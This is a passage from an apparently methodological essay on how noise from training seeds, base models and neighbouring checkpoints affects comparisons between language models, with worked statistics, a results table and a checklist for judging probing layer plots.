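That result covers only this one base model, since repeated fine-tuning leaves out the variation from pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured both sources of noise in a study of prompts that get around a model's safety training. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds. For the average score of a recipe, these figures give a standard error of

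√(2.7²/n_B + 2.1²/(n_B n_P))

with n_B base models and n_P fine-tuning runs on each. One base model with four fine-tuning runs gives about 2.9 points. Two base models with one run each give 2.4, with half as much fine-tuning. If a developer has released even two pretraining runs of a model, using both is therefore better than fine-tuning one of them again and again.

A project with many single runs may also contain unplanned repeats. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, seed noise obscured most comparisons between pairs of models, but one effect recurred across 15 separately trained models: accuracy fell when the training data included answers without written-out reasoning alongside the reasoning examples. The models differed in other ways, but each was a separate test of that effect.

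### Neighbouring checkpoints as a substitute

Some developers release a series of checkpoints from a single run, and the score varies from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. They propose using this variation as the measure of noise because it needs no extra training. They divide the standard deviation of the last *n* scores by the average of those scores.

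They used their twenty repeated runs to test the idea. For each benchmark, they compared the variation in scores between checkpoints of the same run to the variation between runs. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints usually also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for runs with different initial weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders.

This is good evidence that the wobble can rank tests from steady to noisy. It is weaker evidence that the wobble has the right size, since R² would be just as high if the spread between seeds were always three times the wobble. There is also a reason to expect the wobble to be too small. Write the score of a run's last checkpoint as

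score = level of the run + wobble at that step

The variance between the last checkpoints of different runs is then the variance of the runs' levels plus the variance of the wobble around them. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run share its level, so their spread reflects only the wobble. Measuring the variance of the levels requires more than one run. Heineman and colleagues measured it separately by averaging the last 20 checkpoints of each run before comparing runs.

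Results from PolyPythias suggest that checkpoints from a single run can miss important variation between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that a run's answers to multiple-choice questions grew steadily closer to its final answers during training, but agreement between runs with different seeds stayed only moderate. Probe directions showed a similar pattern. By the end of training, they differed by only about 20 degrees between successive checkpoints, whereas Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found differences of more than 80 degrees between seeds of BERT. Neither result concerns probe scores, but both show that a run can stabilize without becoming more similar to runs with other seeds.

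The number of checkpoints also matters. Heineman and colleagues drew subsets from 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate how much scores vary between checkpoints. On 34 of 39 benchmarks, 20 checkpoints were enough to get within 20 percent of the value from all 30 at least 95 percent of the time. This result is somewhat optimistic because the 20 were drawn from the same 30 they were compared against. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimate would be within 20 percent of the true value only about 78 percent of the time.

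Neighbouring checkpoints are more useful for rejecting a gap than for confirming one. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues studied whether language models improve if they first train briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. For 12 combinations of model size and training data, they compared the gain at the last checkpoint with the average gain over six checkpoints from the second half of training. On the average of ten general benchmarks, the two figures had the same sign in all 12 cases. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical acceptability, the signs differed in six cases. In one of these, a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 when averaged over the six checkpoints.

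If a gap between two models is absent from checkpoints saved a few thousand steps earlier, it is poor evidence for any effect of the training recipe. Even a gap that persists across checkpoints may be specific to one training run, so averaging over late checkpoints improves a comparison but doesn't substitute for more runs.

### Repeating the comparison that matters most

Yamaguchi and colleagues could not repeat every experiment. Their experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens of text. They repeated only the configuration their conclusions most depended on, training two more models with the bracket warm-up and two without. These four runs used about 84 billion tokens, equivalent to about 8 percent of that total. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order.

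The table shows the effect of the warm-up for each seed, averaged over the same six checkpoints. The intervals are t intervals for the average of the three effects. Results are in percentage points except in the last row, which gives the loss on repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of general benchmarks | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
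| HellaSwag | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 | 2.1 to 4.4 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| BLiMP | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to 1.8 |
| Loss on repeating a list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.14 to 0.08 |

The general gain is clearly real for this configuration, even with only three seeds. The effects on RACE and BLiMP changed sign across seeds, so a single run could have suggested either a gain or a loss in grammar.

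The last row shows that variation across checkpoints can be a poor substitute for variation across seeds. With the first seed, the improvement was three times its standard deviation across checkpoints, well above the one standard deviation that Yamaguchi and colleagues require to call a gain stable, but the second seed reversed it. They base their claim about retrieval on the loss falling in all 12 combinations of size and data. If the warm-up did nothing and the 12 results were independent, all of them would change in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. The results may be less independent than this assumes, because they may share seeds or warm-up data, but agreement across 12 varied settings is still better evidence than one setting with a small error bar.

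Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the configuration with the largest general gain among their 3-billion-parameter models, which introduces another bias because the largest of several noisy results is usually a little inflated. The two new seeds don't have this bias. Their average gain on the general benchmarks was 1.8 points, almost the same as the first seed's. On repeating the list, their average effect was −0.013, less than a fifth of the original effect.

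When repeating a full-size training run is impractical, researchers can repeat the comparison with a smaller model. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares four variants of a language model and retrains each with three seeds at one small setting. The proposed variant's loss was 0.0495 lower than the standard model's and 0.0153 lower than another variant's. One-sided t-tests against all three alternatives gave p-values below 0.005. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences at that size, but the tests don't measure how much the larger models vary between seeds.

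### Eight seeds, and the case for synthetic tasks

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work, with eight seeds. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On two tests of finding information in a document, they differed by 8 and 9 points. Prompted by a reviewer, Allen-Zhu ran a second experiment that fixed the data order and varied only the initial weights. The scores still varied widely, though HellaSwag was again among the steadier tests.

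Allen-Zhu treats only differences larger than these swings as meaningful. For single runs, this is about as strict as the usual two-standard-deviation test, because the range of eight values from a bell curve is on average 2.85 standard deviations, or 2.0 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. A range of 4 points on LAMBADA thus suggests that two runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 2 points, which is as large as many improvements that papers report at this scale.

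Allen-Zhu instead compares architectures on controlled synthetic tasks. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and has to name the item *k* links after a given one, without writing down any steps. The others test how many dependencies a model can follow at once, how many facts it can store, and how well it handles mental arithmetic and nested grammar. Each task isolates one skill and supplies unlimited training data, so even small models learn it and differences between architectures become large. The paper's main proposal, *Canon layers*, mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Adding them at least doubled the number of links a model could follow, an effect so large that a careful estimate of noise is hardly necessary. The models trained on ordinary text could not show such a difference, because all of them were close to guessing even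 on questions with only two links.

An advantage on artificial tasks may not carry over to real text. Gated DeltaNet, a faster alternative to the standard transformer, contains a small component similar to a Canon layer. When Allen-Zhu removed it, performance on the arithmetic and grammar tasks was ruined, but the model trained on ordinary text was hardly affected. Allen-Zhu sees this as a reason to use synthetic tasks, since they can reveal differences that ordinary training at this scale obscures. But the component may also matter little for real text, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

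Other effects did carry over. Removing the corresponding component from Mamba2, another architecture, reduced its performance to that of a simpler model on both kinds of data. Allen-Zhu also reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agree with the synthetic results, but calls validation at industrial scale crucial.

Probing researchers can make a similar trade by studying Othello models, which are small enough to retrain and for which the correct board state is always known. In Brodjian and colleagues' experiments, probe scores varied so little between seeds that a one-point difference would stand out. Such a difference would be reliable evidence about Othello models, but researchers would still need evidence that language models behave the same way.

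### Judging a published layer plot

A reader who sees two layer curves separated by a small gap can check five things.

1. **What the error bars cover.** If the authors repeated only the probe fits or resampled only the test examples, the bars support a claim about two checkpoints. If the caption doesn't explain the bars, it is safest to assume this.
2. **How many times the authors trained each model.** One run gives no estimate of training noise, and three give only a rough one.
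3. **Whether the runs are paired.** If each run of one model started from a checkpoint of the other, the reader needs the differences within pairs.
4. **How the authors chose the layer.** A gap at a layer named in advance is much stronger evidence than the largest gap among 12 or 24.
5. **What a network with random weights scores.** If both curves are close to that score at the layer in question, the gap is poor evidence that either model learned the property there.
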